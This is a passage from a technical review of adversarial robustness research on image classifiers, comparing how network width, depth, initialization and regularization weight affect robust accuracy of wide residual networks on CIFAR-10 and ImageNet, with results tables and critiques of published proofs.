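4. Add 0.1 × (ζ − ratio) to λ, and set λ to zero if the result is negative.
5. Update the weights using the clean loss plus λ times the rise in loss, then go on to the next batch.

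If the clean loss is 0.50 and the attack raises it by 0.02, the ratio of clean loss to that rise is 25. Because this is below 30, λ increases by 0.5. The larger λ puts more weight on stability, which tends to shrink the rise in loss and bring the ratio back towards 30. Wide networks have a lower clean loss and a larger rise under attack, so they need a larger λ to reach the same ratio.

| Network | Best λ by hand | Final λ with WAR | Robust accuracy by hand | Robust accuracy with WAR | GPU hours by hand | GPU hours with WAR |
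|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-1 | 9 | 9.12 | 48.01% | 48.06% | 72 | 30 |
| WRN-34-5 | 12 | 14.37 | 55.61% | 55.62% | 120 | 38 |
| WRN-34-10 | 18 | 16.43 | 56.43% | 56.46% | 192 | 50 |

The totals for WAR include 18 hours of tuning on the thin network. For WRN-34-10, WAR matched the accuracy of the manual search with about a quarter of the computation. But a full search takes a lot of computation. A single run at λ = 12 would have taken 32 hours and come within half a point of the best result. The more useful lesson may be that λ = 6 is too small for wide networks.

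Under AutoAttack, the WRN-34-10 trained with WAR was 54.73% accurate, compared with 53.08% for the original TRADES network. Some of this gain may come from the changed learning-rate schedule. The 54.73% is also a little surprising, because the network trained at λ = 18 was only 54.06% accurate under FAB, which is just one of the attacks in AutoAttack.

Trained using WAR with 500,000 extra unlabelled images, WRN-28-10 reached 60.02% accuracy under AutoAttack and WRN-28-20 reached 61.84%. Doubling the width, which roughly quadruples the parameters, added 1.8 percentage points. Wu and colleagues give one figure for each network, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

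The best λ for WRN-34-10 also depends on the training method, so λ = 18 is not a general rule. When Wu and colleagues combined TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation, which briefly changes the network's weights as well as its inputs to raise the loss, robust accuracy was 59.01% at λ = 6, 59.34% at 12 and 58.72% at 18. The choice of λ mattered much less with this method.

### Comparing widths at equal clean accuracy

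In *Benefits of Overparameterized Convolutional Residual Networks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained wide residual networks with TRADES on CIFAR-10. They chose λ separately for each network size so that all the networks had a clean accuracy of about 80%. Any difference in robust accuracy therefore comes mostly from how often attacks change correct predictions to wrong ones.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20 steps of PGD |
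|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-1 | 78.58% | 46.14% |
| WRN-34-2 | 79.29% | 51.63% |
| WRN-34-4 | 80.79% | 55.28% |

The widest network was 9.1 points more robust than the narrowest. Its clean accuracy was only 2.2 points higher, so imperfect matching explains little of the gap. Wider networks were also more robust at each of three smaller depths. The absolute robustness figures may be slightly high because Liu and colleagues used a PGD step size of 0.003, which Wu and colleagues had found less effective than their step size of 0.007. Liu and colleagues also tested widening factors only up to 4, while Wu and colleagues found that the benefit faded between 5 and 10 at a fixed λ.

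Liu and colleagues also prove that a large convolutional residual network can match both the values and the slopes of the function to be learned, if that function is smooth enough. The network's Lipschitz constant can then be close to that of the function itself, so wide networks don't have to be steep. However, the guarantee improves extremely slowly in high dimensions, and they note that it remains unclear how practical training could find such networks.

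Results from other comparisons are mixed. In von Berg and colleagues' experiments with standard training, the average distance to the decision boundary generally grew with width. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) found that more parameters don't necessarily make adversarially trained networks more robust. This isn't fully independent support for Wu and colleagues, because Quanquan Gu is an author of both papers.

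### Fixed settings and width itself

The TRADES results of Wu and colleagues look quite different when each width has its own best λ:

| Widening factor | Best λ | Clean accuracy | Perturbation stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 73.78% | 71.92% | 48.01% |
| 5 | 12 | 81.59% | 72.00% | 55.61% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.21% | 72.04% | 56.43% |

All three networks now have almost identical stability, about 72%, and the wider ones have higher clean accuracy. The wider networks are also more stable on the images they classify correctly (68.6% at width 10 versus 65.1% at width 1). A wide network can therefore be as stable as a narrow one, but it needs a larger λ.

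The lower stability at a fixed λ therefore reflects the training setting more than the width. The same λ balances accuracy and stability differently in networks of different widths, so a comparison at λ = 6 can hide an advantage of the wider network. With suitable values of λ, width improved robustness throughout the range that Wu and colleagues tested with TRADES, but the gains shrank sharply as width increased. Going from width 1 to width 5 added 7.6 points under PGD. Going from 5 to 10 added only 0.8 points under PGD and 1.5 under FAB, while adding about 34 million parameters.

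## How initialization changes the effect of width and depth

The random initial weights, like the regularization weight, can change whether a larger network looks more robust. Zhu and colleagues tried to reconcile Wu and colleagues' warning about width with the law of robustness, which seems to favour large networks. Besides their result on width, they conclude that the effect of depth depends on the scale of the initial weights. However, they measure robustness to random changes to the input, which only loosely predicts accuracy under attack.

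### Random changes instead of attacks

Zhu and colleagues pick a random point x̂ within Euclidean distance ε of an image x. They then use the slope of the network at x to estimate how far the scores move:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla f(x)^{\top}(\hat x-x)\big\|_2$$

The average is over images, random changes and random starting weights. They call this quantity perturbation stability, but a larger value means a less robust network, the reverse of Wu and colleagues' measure of the same name. "Average sensitivity" is a clearer name.

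With 3,072 inputs, a random change moves a single score only about a seventieth as far as the worst change of the same length. This ratio is the same for every network with one output, so it doesn't distort comparisons between widths. A bigger problem is that the measure ignores the margin, since rescaling the scores changes the average sensitivity but not which attacks succeed. The measure also uses only the slope at the clean image, while an attacker can exploit a steep region anywhere within ε.

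### Carrying a small change through random layers

Consider a fully connected ReLU network with H layers, d inputs, m units in each hidden layer, C outputs, no biases, and initial weights drawn from normal distributions with mean zero. If a small change v reaches a hidden layer whose weights have variance β², the weighted sum in each unit changes by a random amount with variance β²‖v‖². The expected squared changes add up to mβ²‖v‖² over all m units. On average, half the units are off and pass on no change, so the layer multiplies the expected squared length of the change by mβ²/2.

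The output layer has no ReLU and multiplies the squared length by C times its own variance. For the whole network, with variance β₁² in the first layer and β_H² in the last, the average is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\text{output change}\|^2}{\|v\|^2}=\frac{m\beta_1^2}{2}\left(\frac{m\beta^2}{2}\right)^{H-2}C\,\beta_H^2$$

Zhu and colleagues compare three common choices of variance, known as LeCun, He and NTK initialization. NTK stands for neural tangent kernel, a function that describes how a network learns when its weights barely move. The last two columns give the square root of the formula for CIFAR-10, with 3,072 inputs and ten classes.

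| Initialization | First layer | Middle layers | Output layer | Change, 2 layers | Change, 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | 1/d | 1/m | 1/m | 0.040 | 0.0025 |
| He | 2/d | 2/m | 2/m | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| NTK | 2/m | 2/m | 1/C | 1 | 1 |

The width cancels in all three cases. Depth matters only under LeCun initialization, where each extra layer multiplies a typical change by about 0.71.

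But this doesn't make a deep LeCun network harder to fool. Dividing every He weight by √2 gives a LeCun weight, and in a ReLU network without biases, dividing one layer's weights by √2 divides the output by √2. With ten layers, the LeCun network's scores are therefore the He network's scores divided by 32, so both networks choose the same class for every image and the same attacks succeed against both. NTK initialization also multiplies the He network's scores by a constant, about 12 for CIFAR-10. So before training, the three initializations give equally robust classifiers, and their average sensitivities differ only because their scores have different sizes.

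The worst-case slope of an untrained network also depends on its initialization. For a variant of He initialization, the bound of Dirksen and colleagues is about 100 with ten layers and 3,072 inputs, leaving out a constant factor. *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023) shows that dividing by √d, where d is the number of inputs, converts the bound to the usual He initialization. This lowers it to about 1.8, although the network makes the same decisions.

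The initialization scale can still matter after training because it affects how the network learns. If the starting outputs are large, tiny weight changes are enough to fit the labels. The tutorial *The lazy (NTK) and rich ($\mu$P) regimes* (2024) explains that a network needs small starting outputs for its hidden layers to change substantially and learn new features.

### Width and depth in lazy training

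Zhu and colleagues' main theorem covers fully connected ReLU networks in lazy training, with inputs of length 1 and a small ε. For NTK initialization, it bounds the average sensitivity, divided by ε, by a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{H^3m}{C}}\;e^{-m/H^3}+1$$

The 1 comes from the untrained network, and the other term accounts for the change in slope during training. That second term rises with width at first, then falls once the exponential dominates. For ten layers and ten classes, it peaks at about 136 when the width m is 500 and is nearly zero by 16,384 units. Zhu and colleagues conclude that width hurts underparametrized networks, helps overparametrized ones, and eventually makes no difference.

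The bound has the same form under He initialization, and in both cases depth raises the first term. Under LeCun initialization, the bound has an additional factor of (1/√2)^(H−2), so it shrinks exponentially with depth. Zhu and colleagues warn that deep LeCun networks are hard to train because the signal shrinks too.

The theorem supports these conclusions less firmly than it seems to. The peak is at m = H³/2 regardless of the number of training examples, even though whether a network is overparametrized depends on that number. The proof also relies on borrowed lemmas that require m to be at least about d × H × log m. For MNIST and ten layers, that minimum is roughly 90,000 units, ignoring constants, so the rise below 500 units is far outside the range where the lemmas apply.

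The exponential factor itself appears to rest on a faulty step. The proof bounds the probability that training changes the slope by more than t, then integrates this bound over every t from zero upwards. To derive the bound, it sets the squared distance that the weights move to

$$\frac{Ct^2-m}{H^3(m+1)}$$

This is negative when t is below √(m/C), so the bound doesn't apply there. At t = 0, the bound would mean that training almost certainly leaves the slope exactly unchanged. If the bound is used only where it applies, the argument allows an average change of about √(m/C), which grows with width as fast as the bound in Wu and colleagues' lemma. The conclusion may still be true, but this proof doesn't seem to establish it.

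The experiments are better evidence that average sensitivity first rises and then falls as width increases. Zhu and colleagues trained fully connected networks on clean MNIST images, with eleven widths from 16 to 16,384 units and depths of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers. To check that training was lazy, they divided the distance the weights moved by the size of the starting weights. With He initialization, this ratio was small in two-layer networks and fell as width increased. Sensitivity rose and then fell at all five depths.

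Greater depth raised the average sensitivity under He initialization and lowered it under LeCun initialization, as predicted. Results under NTK initialization resembled those under He, except in two-layer networks. Convolutional networks showed larger differences between depths. ResNet-34 was more sensitive than ResNet-18, but the reversal in the effect of width was barely visible in either. These experiments measured sensitivity after standard training, so they don't show how accurate the networks were under attack. Score size may also explain some of the differences in sensitivity.

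### Training that moves the weights a long way

Zhu and colleagues also give a condition under which training can't be lazy. It holds, for example, when every weight starts with a standard deviation of 1/m² and m is much larger than both H² and d. With 1,000 units per layer, this standard deviation is one millionth, compared with 0.045 under He initialization. A hidden layer's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights, is then 0.001. For inputs of length 1, a network's output can't exceed the product of its layers' norms, so the layers have to grow to hundreds of times their starting size or more to fit labels of ordinary size.

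For two-layer networks with one output and starting weights this small, Zhu and colleagues prove an upper bound on average sensitivity that falls with width. The bound applies early in training, under gradient descent on the squared error. It requires the width to be much larger than the square of the number of training examples, which is 3.6 billion for MNIST's 60,000 images.

This result has little bearing on trained networks. The proof bounds the slope by a sum over the hidden units, in which each term is the size of the unit's output weight times the length of its input weight vector. For inputs of length 1, the same sum bounds the output, so the bound forces both the slope and the output towards zero as width grows. The network is insensitive because it has hardly begun to learn its labels.

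In experiments, Zhu and colleagues trained the two-layer MNIST networks for 50 epochs. With small starting weights, average sensitivity was much lower than in lazy training, and it fell steadily with width. But the starting weights also shrank with width, so the widest networks may simply have learned less in that time. A ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 still reached 92.14% clean accuracy with small starting weights, compared with 92.89% under He initialization.

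With even smaller starting weights, sensitivity again fell with width, but the differences between initializations were smaller than Zhu and colleagues expected. They suggest that their bound may be loose. Part of the mismatch may also come from how they read the bound. For a standard deviation of 1/m², they state that it falls as m^(−2.5), but this leaves out the larger of its two terms. The full bound falls only as about m^(−1.5).

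Other papers link starting weights to robustness. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) finds that, among deep networks without activation functions, those that learn features reach the solutions most robust to added noise. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) derives robustness bounds for graph networks and other models. These bounds depend on the norm of the starting weights and the number of training epochs. If the loss is strongly convex, the influence of the starting weights fades during training, but the loss of a deep network is not convex, so the influence might last longer there.

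### Adversarial training of very wide networks

Gao and colleagues argue that robustness requires more capacity, although Zhu and colleagues list them among the researchers who found that capacity harms robustness. They prove that a family of networks able to robustly fit any labels on any N sufficiently separated points must have a VC dimension of at least about N × d, whereas about N log N is enough for ordinary fitting. With CIFAR-10's N and d, these are about 154 million and 540,000. Their separation condition lets the protected regions almost touch, which is the hardest case for robust memorization.

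Their guarantee that adversarial training comes close to the lowest robust loss near the starting weights requires a width of at least about

$$m\ \ge\ \max\left(\frac{R^9H^{16}}{\eta^7},\ d^2\right)$$

where R sets how far the weights may move and η is the allowed gap. The proof has to deal with an attack that can jump to a different image after a tiny change in the weights, which makes the loss discontinuous. Gao and colleagues treat each new set of attacked images as a loss function chosen by an opponent. For any fixed set of images, the network is almost linear in its weights, so gradient descent still makes progress.

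This argument works whichever attack is used in training, but the guarantee covers only that attack and may give no protection against others. Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained networks, for example, failed completely against PGD.

The required width is also very large. Doubling the depth multiplies its first term by 65,536, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more depth can only make their bound worse. For two-layer networks with smooth activations, a width of about R⁴/η² is enough. Gao and colleagues also show that robust weights exist near the starting point if the corresponding kernel model can fit the data robustly, but the R required can grow exponentially with d. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020) later proved that a polynomial width is enough for a low robust training loss in two-layer ReLU networks.

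A low training loss doesn't rule out robust overfitting. *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs* (2023) extends lazy theory to adversarial training and derives formulas for how infinitely wide networks change during training. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* cites a 2025 result by Fu and Wang that prolonged adversarial training eventually reduces robustness.

### Comparing the predictions

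The theories bound different quantities and make different predictions. In this table, "better" means a smaller bound on the quantity listed in the second column, which is sensitivity, slope or loss.

| Theory | Quantity bounded | Training | Initialization | Average or worst case | More width | More depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Average sensitivity, from above | Lazy | LeCun | Average | Worse, then better, then no effect | Better |
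| Zhu and colleagues | Average sensitivity, from above | Lazy | He or NTK | Average | Worse, then better, then no effect | Worse |
| Zhu and colleagues | Average sensitivity, from above | Not lazy, early stage | Very small weights | Average | Better | Two layers only |
| Wu and colleagues | Local Lipschitz constant, from above | Lazy | Variant of He | Worst case near one input | Worse | Worse |
| Bubeck and Sellke | Global Lipschitz constant, from below | Any | Any | Worst case anywhere | Smoother fit possible | Smoother fit possible |
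| Gao and colleagues | Loss under the training attack, from above | Lazy, adversarial | Variant of He | Training attack only | Better | Worse |

As width grows, Wu and colleagues' upper bound on the slope rises and Bubeck and Sellke's lower bound falls, so the two results are compatible despite appearing to conflict. Together, the bounds allow a wider range of slopes, and training determines where in that range the actual slope ends up.

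The upper bounds also differ widely in how they depend on depth. According to Zhu and colleagues, the bound in the 2021 paper *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* multiplies √m by about 5,800 for ten layers, while Wu and colleagues' bound multiplies it by about 3. A gap this large suggests that at least one bound is very loose, so neither is a good guide to how much depth harms a network.

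### Residual networks with batch normalization

The networks that researchers usually train adversarially on CIFAR-10 have convolutions, shortcuts and batch normalization. Normalization removes most of the difference between LeCun and He initialization. Shrinking every weight before a normalization step by a factor of √2 shrinks the values and their standard deviation equally, so the normalized values stay the same. In a wide residual network, normalization comes before the final layer and before every convolution except the first. Switching a WRN-28-10 from He to LeCun weights therefore shrinks its starting scores by a factor of only √2, compared with 16,384 in a plain 28-layer ReLU network. The prediction that depth helps under LeCun initialization thus has little relevance to these adversarially trained networks.

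Initialization can still affect how fast these networks learn. Dividing the weights before a normalization step by √2 multiplies their gradient by √2, so a training step at the same learning rate changes them twice as much relative to their size. This works like a higher learning rate and does not affect how the layers carry a change forward.

The prediction that depth hurts under He initialization doesn't fit the available results from adversarial training either. Xie and Yuille found that robust accuracy on ImageNet rose steadily as depth increased from 152 to 638 layers. Zhu and colleagues' ResNet experiment was consistent with the prediction, but it used standard training and measured average sensitivity.

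The width predictions depend on whether training is lazy. *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024) explains that in the limit of infinite width, a network with standard initialization keeps its features fixed during training, while the features of realistic networks change. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) attributes the difference to finite width and larger training steps. *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) tracks the kernel through standard and adversarial training, and describes an early phase in which it changes and a later phase in which it stays nearly fixed. If the later phase is lazy, the weights stay close to where the early phase left them, not to their random starting values, so formulas based on the starting variance no longer apply.

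Bubeck and Sellke's law carries over better because it assumes nothing about initialization or training. After training, batch normalization is a fixed scaling and shift, so a residual network that uses it can still satisfy the law's premises. Gao and colleagues' qualitative claim that a wide enough network can fit attacked images is also consistent with Mądry and colleagues' results for a wide residual network.

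In ordinary comparisons, changing a network's width may also change how lazy its training is, meaning how little its features change. The maximal-update parametrization (μP) avoids this by scaling the weights and updates so that width doesn't affect how much the features change. Repeating Wu and colleagues' experiments with μP would help show whether wide networks lose stability because of their size or because their features change less during training.

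## Depth against width, and where in the network to place capacity

Theories of initialization and lazy training give little guidance on how to allocate a fixed budget of parameters or FLOPs, so researchers have compared depth and width by training many networks. One can enlarge a WRN-34-10 by adding residual blocks or channels to any of its three stages. The best choice depends partly on whether parameters or FLOPs are limited.

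### What a block costs in each stage

WRN-34-10 has five blocks in each stage. Adding one more has these costs:

| Stage | Positions | Channels | Extra parameters | Extra FLOPs per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 × 32 | 160 | 0.46 million | 0.47 billion |
| 2 | 16 × 16 | 320 | 1.84 million | 0.47 billion |
| 3 | 8 × 8 | 640 | 7.37 million | 0.47 billion |

As in WRN-28-10, the last stage holds most of the parameters but does no more computation than the others. Removing four blocks from stage 3 frees enough parameters for 64 blocks in stage 1, but only enough FLOPs for four. Comparing networks at equal parameter counts therefore favours those that put their capacity in the early stages.

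### Deeper or wider, with all stages alike

Xie and Yuille had only made their ImageNet networks deeper, but Gowal and colleagues varied both depth and width on CIFAR-10. They used ordinary PGD training on twelve wide residual networks, with and without the 500,000 extra images. The table gives robust accuracy under their strong set of attacks.

| Depth | Width 10 | Width 15 | Width 20 | Width 10, extra images | Width 15, extra images | Width 20, extra images |
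|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 50.80% | 51.79% | 51.78% | 58.41% | 59.81% | 59.90% |
| 34 | 51.18% | 51.12% | 52.91% | 58.52% | 59.61% | 60.90% |
| 40 | 51.89% | 52.18% | 53.19% | 59.47% | 60.44% | 60.97% |
| 46 | 52.02% | 52.74% | 53.24% | 59.40% | 60.56% | 61.14% |

The best comparison in the grid is between WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20, because both have about 147 million parameters, use about 21 billion FLOPs per image and take about five hours to train. The deeper network was more robust by 0.96 points without the extra images and by 0.66 points with them.

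In the rest of the grid, depth also gave more robustness than width for the added compute, though less clearly. Going from 28 to 46 layers takes about 1.8 times as much compute, and on average it raised robustness by 1.2 points without extra images and 1.0 with them. Doubling the width from 10 to 20 takes four times as much compute, and it raised robustness by 1.3 points without extra images and 1.8 with them. Depth's advantage was larger without extra images.

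These differences aren't much larger than the noise. Ten runs of WRN-28-10 had a standard deviation of about 0.23 points, and for the other sizes Gowal and colleagues trained two networks and kept the one that did better on validation images. Without extra images, WRN-28-20 did no better than WRN-28-15, so its result may be low by chance. WRN-46-10 has about 20% fewer parameters than WRN-28-15 and was 0.2 points better without extra images but 0.4 points worse with them. The training settings were also the same for every size, which may have put the wider networks at a disadvantage, as a fixed λ did in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

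### Fewer blocks in the last stage

Gowal and colleagues enlarged all three stages together, whereas Hanxun Huang and colleagues varied each stage separately in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021). They started from WRN-34-10 and gave each stage 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks, for 125 combinations. They trained every network with PGD on CIFAR-10 and tested it with 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255.

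Networks with more parameters were not reliably more robust. Some with over 80 million parameters did worse than some with 20 million, and among networks of about 20 million, robust accuracy varied by about 6 points. The best network had 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its three stages and about half the parameters of WRN-34-10, which ranked 45th.

The best of 125 networks probably ranked first partly by luck, but luck doesn't easily explain why all of the top five had only 1 or 3 blocks in stage 3, the last stage. If the depth of that stage made no difference, this would happen about 1% of the time. Huang and colleagues also changed one stage at a time, keeping five blocks in the other two. Removing blocks from stage 1 or stage 2 lowered robust accuracy, while removing them from stage 3 raised it.

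The last stage is still useful. Without it, robust accuracy was 2 points lower than WRN-34-10's, which is a small loss for a network with 76% fewer parameters.

### Fewer channels in the last stage

Huang and colleagues then varied the widening factor of each stage from 10 down to 2, again one stage at a time. In the first two stages, robust accuracy fell as the factor went from 10 to 4 and then hardly changed. In the last stage, it rose as the factor was reduced to 4, then fell at 2. The best setting, 10-10-4, has 160, 320 and 256 channels in the three stages. Its robust accuracy was about the same as the 9-7-1 network's, roughly 54%, with 17 million parameters instead of 22 million.

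They then multiplied all three widths by a scaling ratio γ. The FLOPs in this table follow from the layer sizes:

| γ | Widening factors | Parameters | FLOPs per image | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.5-2.5-1 | 1.07 million | 0.3 billion | 80.61% | 50.90% |
| 0.5 | 5-5-2 | 4.27 million | 1.2 billion | 84.31% | 54.07% |
| 1 | 10-10-4 | 17.05 million | 4.8 billion | 87.00% | 54.99% |
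| 1.5 | 15-15-6 | 38.33 million | 10.8 billion | 87.68% | 55.33% |
| 2 | 20-20-8 | 68.12 million | 19.1 billion | 88.12% | 55.35% |

WRN-34-10 scores about 52% on the same test. The network with γ = 0.5 beats it by about 2 points with less than a tenth of its parameters and less than a fifth of its FLOPs. Above γ = 1, quadrupling the parameters and FLOPs adds only 0.36 points. Huang and colleagues call the largest network WRN-34-R.

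Evaluating with PGD may overstate these gains. Huang and colleagues compared WRN-34-R with WRN-34-12, a standard network with about the same number of parameters. After ordinary PGD training, WRN-34-R was 2.3 points better under PGD but only 0.9 points better under AutoAttack. They report only PGD results for the scaled-down networks, so the small network's 2-point lead over WRN-34-10 could also shrink under AutoAttack.

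They also reduced the last stage's width to 40% in other architectures. AutoAttack accuracy rose by 0.8 points in VGG-11, a plain convolutional network, and by 0.2 points in DenseNet-121, although both lost parameters. They report a gain for a network found by automated search too, but its AutoAttack results after the change match DenseNet's to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with the same change, enlarged to restore its original parameter count, had 31.14% accuracy under PGD, up from 30.48% for the original network.

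### The search for a joint rule

Since fewer blocks and fewer channels in the last stage each helped, Huang and colleagues combined their five best depth settings with five width settings. None of the 25 networks was more robust than the one with widths of 10-10-4 and the usual five blocks per stage. They gave up on a joint rule for depth and width partly because of the compute required. They state that one combination, with 7, 9 and 3 blocks and widths of 10-10-4, needs twice the FLOPs of WRN-34-10, but its layer sizes imply about 7.5 billion FLOPs, 12% more than WRN-34-10's 6.7 billion.

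The failure doesn't rule out a joint rule. The best depth settings and the best width settings both shrink the last stage, so combining them can easily shrink it too far. In the 7-9-3 combination, the last stage has 3.8 million parameters, compared with 35 million in WRN-34-10. Shihua Huang and colleagues later found a joint rule that worked, with blocks in the ratio 2:2:1 across the stages and total depth to total width in the ratio 7:3.

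### Equal parameters or equal FLOPs

WRN-34-R and WRN-34-12 have almost the same number of parameters but very different FLOPs:

| Stage | WRN-34-12, parameters | WRN-34-R, parameters | WRN-34-12, FLOPs | WRN-34-R, FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 million | 8.3 million | 3.1 billion | 8.5 billion |
| 2 | 12.7 million | 35.2 million | 3.2 billion | 9.0 billion |
| 3 | 50.7 million | 24.5 million | 3.2 billion | 1.6 billion |

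WRN-34-R does about twice as much computation in total and nearly three times as much in the first two stages. A fairer opponent at equal FLOPs is WRN-46-14. Shihua Huang and colleagues trained all three networks with TRADES and averaged three runs of each:

| Network | Parameters | FLOPs per image | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-12 | 66.5 million | 9.6 billion | 51.97% | 25.47% |
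| WRN-34-R | 68.1 million | 19.1 billion | 53.23% | 26.31% |
| WRN-46-14 | 128 million | 18.6 billion | 52.63% | 26.28% |

At equal parameters, WRN-34-R leads by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 on CIFAR-100. At equal FLOPs, its lead falls to 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and disappears on CIFAR-100. WRN-34-R still needs only about half the parameters of WRN-46-14, so it is the better choice if memory for weights is the limit. If training time is the limit, FLOPs matter more, and its advantage is small.

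The 9-7-1 network raises the same problem. It has half the parameters of WRN-34-10 but 17 blocks instead of 15, so it uses 14% more FLOPs. The 10-10-4 network avoids the problem because it has 63% fewer parameters and uses 28% fewer FLOPs, so its result is better evidence for a small last stage than WRN-34-R's, although Huang and colleagues tested it only with PGD.

Later researchers have used both parameter and computation budgets. In *RobArch*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) kept ImageNet networks at about 26 million parameters. *GRAPE* (2026) describes a method that starts with a small network and adds capacity during adversarial training, with the aim of finding more compact robust networks at a matched computation budget.

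### Does a smaller last stage make the network less steep?

Hanxun Huang and colleagues explain their finding as a tradeoff. Adversarial training needs capacity, but more width and depth can raise the Lipschitz constant, and they argue that shrinking the last stage gives the best balance. They support this with an upper bound on the expected Lipschitz constant of a convolutional network with random, normally distributed weights:

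$$L \le \prod_{j}\Big(m_j\sqrt{W_{j-1}}+(m_j-k_j+1)\sqrt{W_j}\Big)\,\sigma_j$$

For layer j, W is the number of channels, m is the side length of the grid (32, 16 or 8), k is the side length of the filter and σ is the standard deviation of the weights. The bound is a product of one factor per layer, so it can grow exponentially with depth.

But shrinking the last stage doesn't follow from the formula. A typical layer of WRN-34-10 contributes a factor of about 784σ in stage 1, 537σ in stage 2 and 354σ in stage 3. The factor falls because the grid shrinks faster than √W grows. If σ is the same everywhere, removing a block from stage 1 lowers the bound most, yet in the experiments this made the network less robust. The effect of width also depends on σ, and under He initialization the width cancels here too.

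The proof also has a weakness, because it applies a result for matrices with independent entries to convolutions, whose matrices are mostly zeros and repeat the same few weights at every position.

Their measurements are more useful than the bound. For each test image, they used PGD to look for the largest ratio between the change in the network's scores and the change in the image, then averaged these ratios. Shrinking the last stage lowered the average and raised perturbation stability, as their explanation predicts. Shrinking the width of stage 1 made that stage less steep but did not make the whole network less steep. They suggest that the last stage matters most because it is closest to the output.

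The most informative case is shrinking the width of stage 2, which lowered the slope of the whole network but did not improve clean accuracy, stability or robust accuracy. A lower slope is therefore not enough to improve them. Huang and colleagues can attribute this to lost capacity, but then their explanation can't be used to predict which stage to shrink without already knowing how much capacity each stage needs. The slope also doesn't account for the margin, and neither does Zhu and colleagues' average sensitivity.

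### Does a smaller last stage reduce overfitting?

A large last stage might instead make it easier for the network to overfit the training images, which would explain why removing parameters there helps. But a high parameter count alone doesn't seem harmful, since Gowal and colleagues' networks generally became more robust as they grew from 36.5 million to about 262 million parameters, with most of the growth in the last stage.

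Huang and colleagues' results give some further evidence. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 with early stopping (the epoch with the best PGD accuracy) and without it (the final epoch). RST (robust self-training) uses the 500,000 extra images.

| Training method | WRN-34-12, best | WRN-34-R, best | WRN-34-12, final | WRN-34-R, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 49.18% | 50.03% | 46.06% | 46.75% |
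| TRADES | 51.83% | 53.46% | 48.48% | 50.90% |
| MART | 51.21% | 52.48% | 47.68% | 49.90% |
| RST | 60.96% | 61.56% | 60.90% | 61.49% |

WRN-34-R is better even at the best epoch, so a smaller fall in accuracy late in training can't be the whole reason for its advantage. With PGD training, its accuracy falls slightly more than WRN-34-12's. With TRADES and MART, it falls less, by about 2.6 points compared with 3.4 and 3.5 for WRN-34-12.

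With the extra images, neither network overfits noticeably and the lead shrinks to 0.6 points. This is consistent with overfitting causing part of the difference, though the training method also changed. Robust accuracy on the training images would be more informative. If a large last stage causes overfitting, WRN-34-10 should have higher robust accuracy than the 10-10-4 network on training images but lower robust accuracy on test images.

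### Does computation at high resolution help?

WRN-34-R does most of its extra computation on the larger grids of the first two stages, but that may not be why it is robust. The 10-10-4 network has the same first two stages as WRN-34-10 and was still more robust under PGD, so more computation at high resolution can't explain that gain. Scaling up from 10-10-4 to WRN-34-R quadrupled the computation in those stages, but robust accuracy hardly changed.

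The evidence from ImageNet is more favourable to this explanation. Peng and colleagues started from ResNet-50, which has four stages with 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks, and trained their networks against a fast one-step attack. When they moved an early reduction in resolution slightly later in the network, accuracy under PGD at ε = 4/255 rose from 30.43% to 33.08%. Removing the pooling layer that did the reduction, without replacing it, gave a slightly worse result than moving the reduction, even though later layers then processed larger grids. Part of the benefit may therefore come from avoiding the pooling layer, which discards information, rather than from the added computation.

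Peng and colleagues also found that a small last stage helps. Their best arrangement had 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks in its four stages, and it reached 33.33% with about as many parameters as ResNet-50. But it has 27 blocks instead of 16, and a block costs about the same FLOPs in every stage, so it needs over 50% more computation. The gain could therefore come from the smaller last stage or from the extra computation in the earlier ones. *Robust Principles* (2023) leaves the last stage out when calculating the ratio of width to depth.

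Peng and colleagues found that, at a fixed number of parameters, deeper and narrower networks were more robust, up to a point. Beyond that depth, training led to catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained with a one-step attack loses its robustness to stronger attacks. This limit may come from the one-step attack rather than from depth itself, so networks trained with PGD might benefit from even more depth.

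## Compound scaling rules for robust residual networks

Compound scaling increases a network's depth and width together by a fixed rule. Hanxun Huang and colleagues failed to find such a rule in 2021, but a different group, Shihua Huang and colleagues, found one a year later after adversarially training more than 1,200 networks. For a given number of FLOPs, their rule makes the network much deeper and narrower than the standard wide residual network and keeps its last stage small.

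### 343 depths and 512 widths

Huang and colleagues first varied depth and width separately on CIFAR-10. In one set, each of the three stages had 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9 or 11 blocks, which gives 7³ = 343 networks with 16 to 70 layers. In the other, each stage had a widening factor of 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16 or 20, which gives 8³ = 512 networks. They trained all 855 networks using TRADES for 100 epochs with λ = 6.

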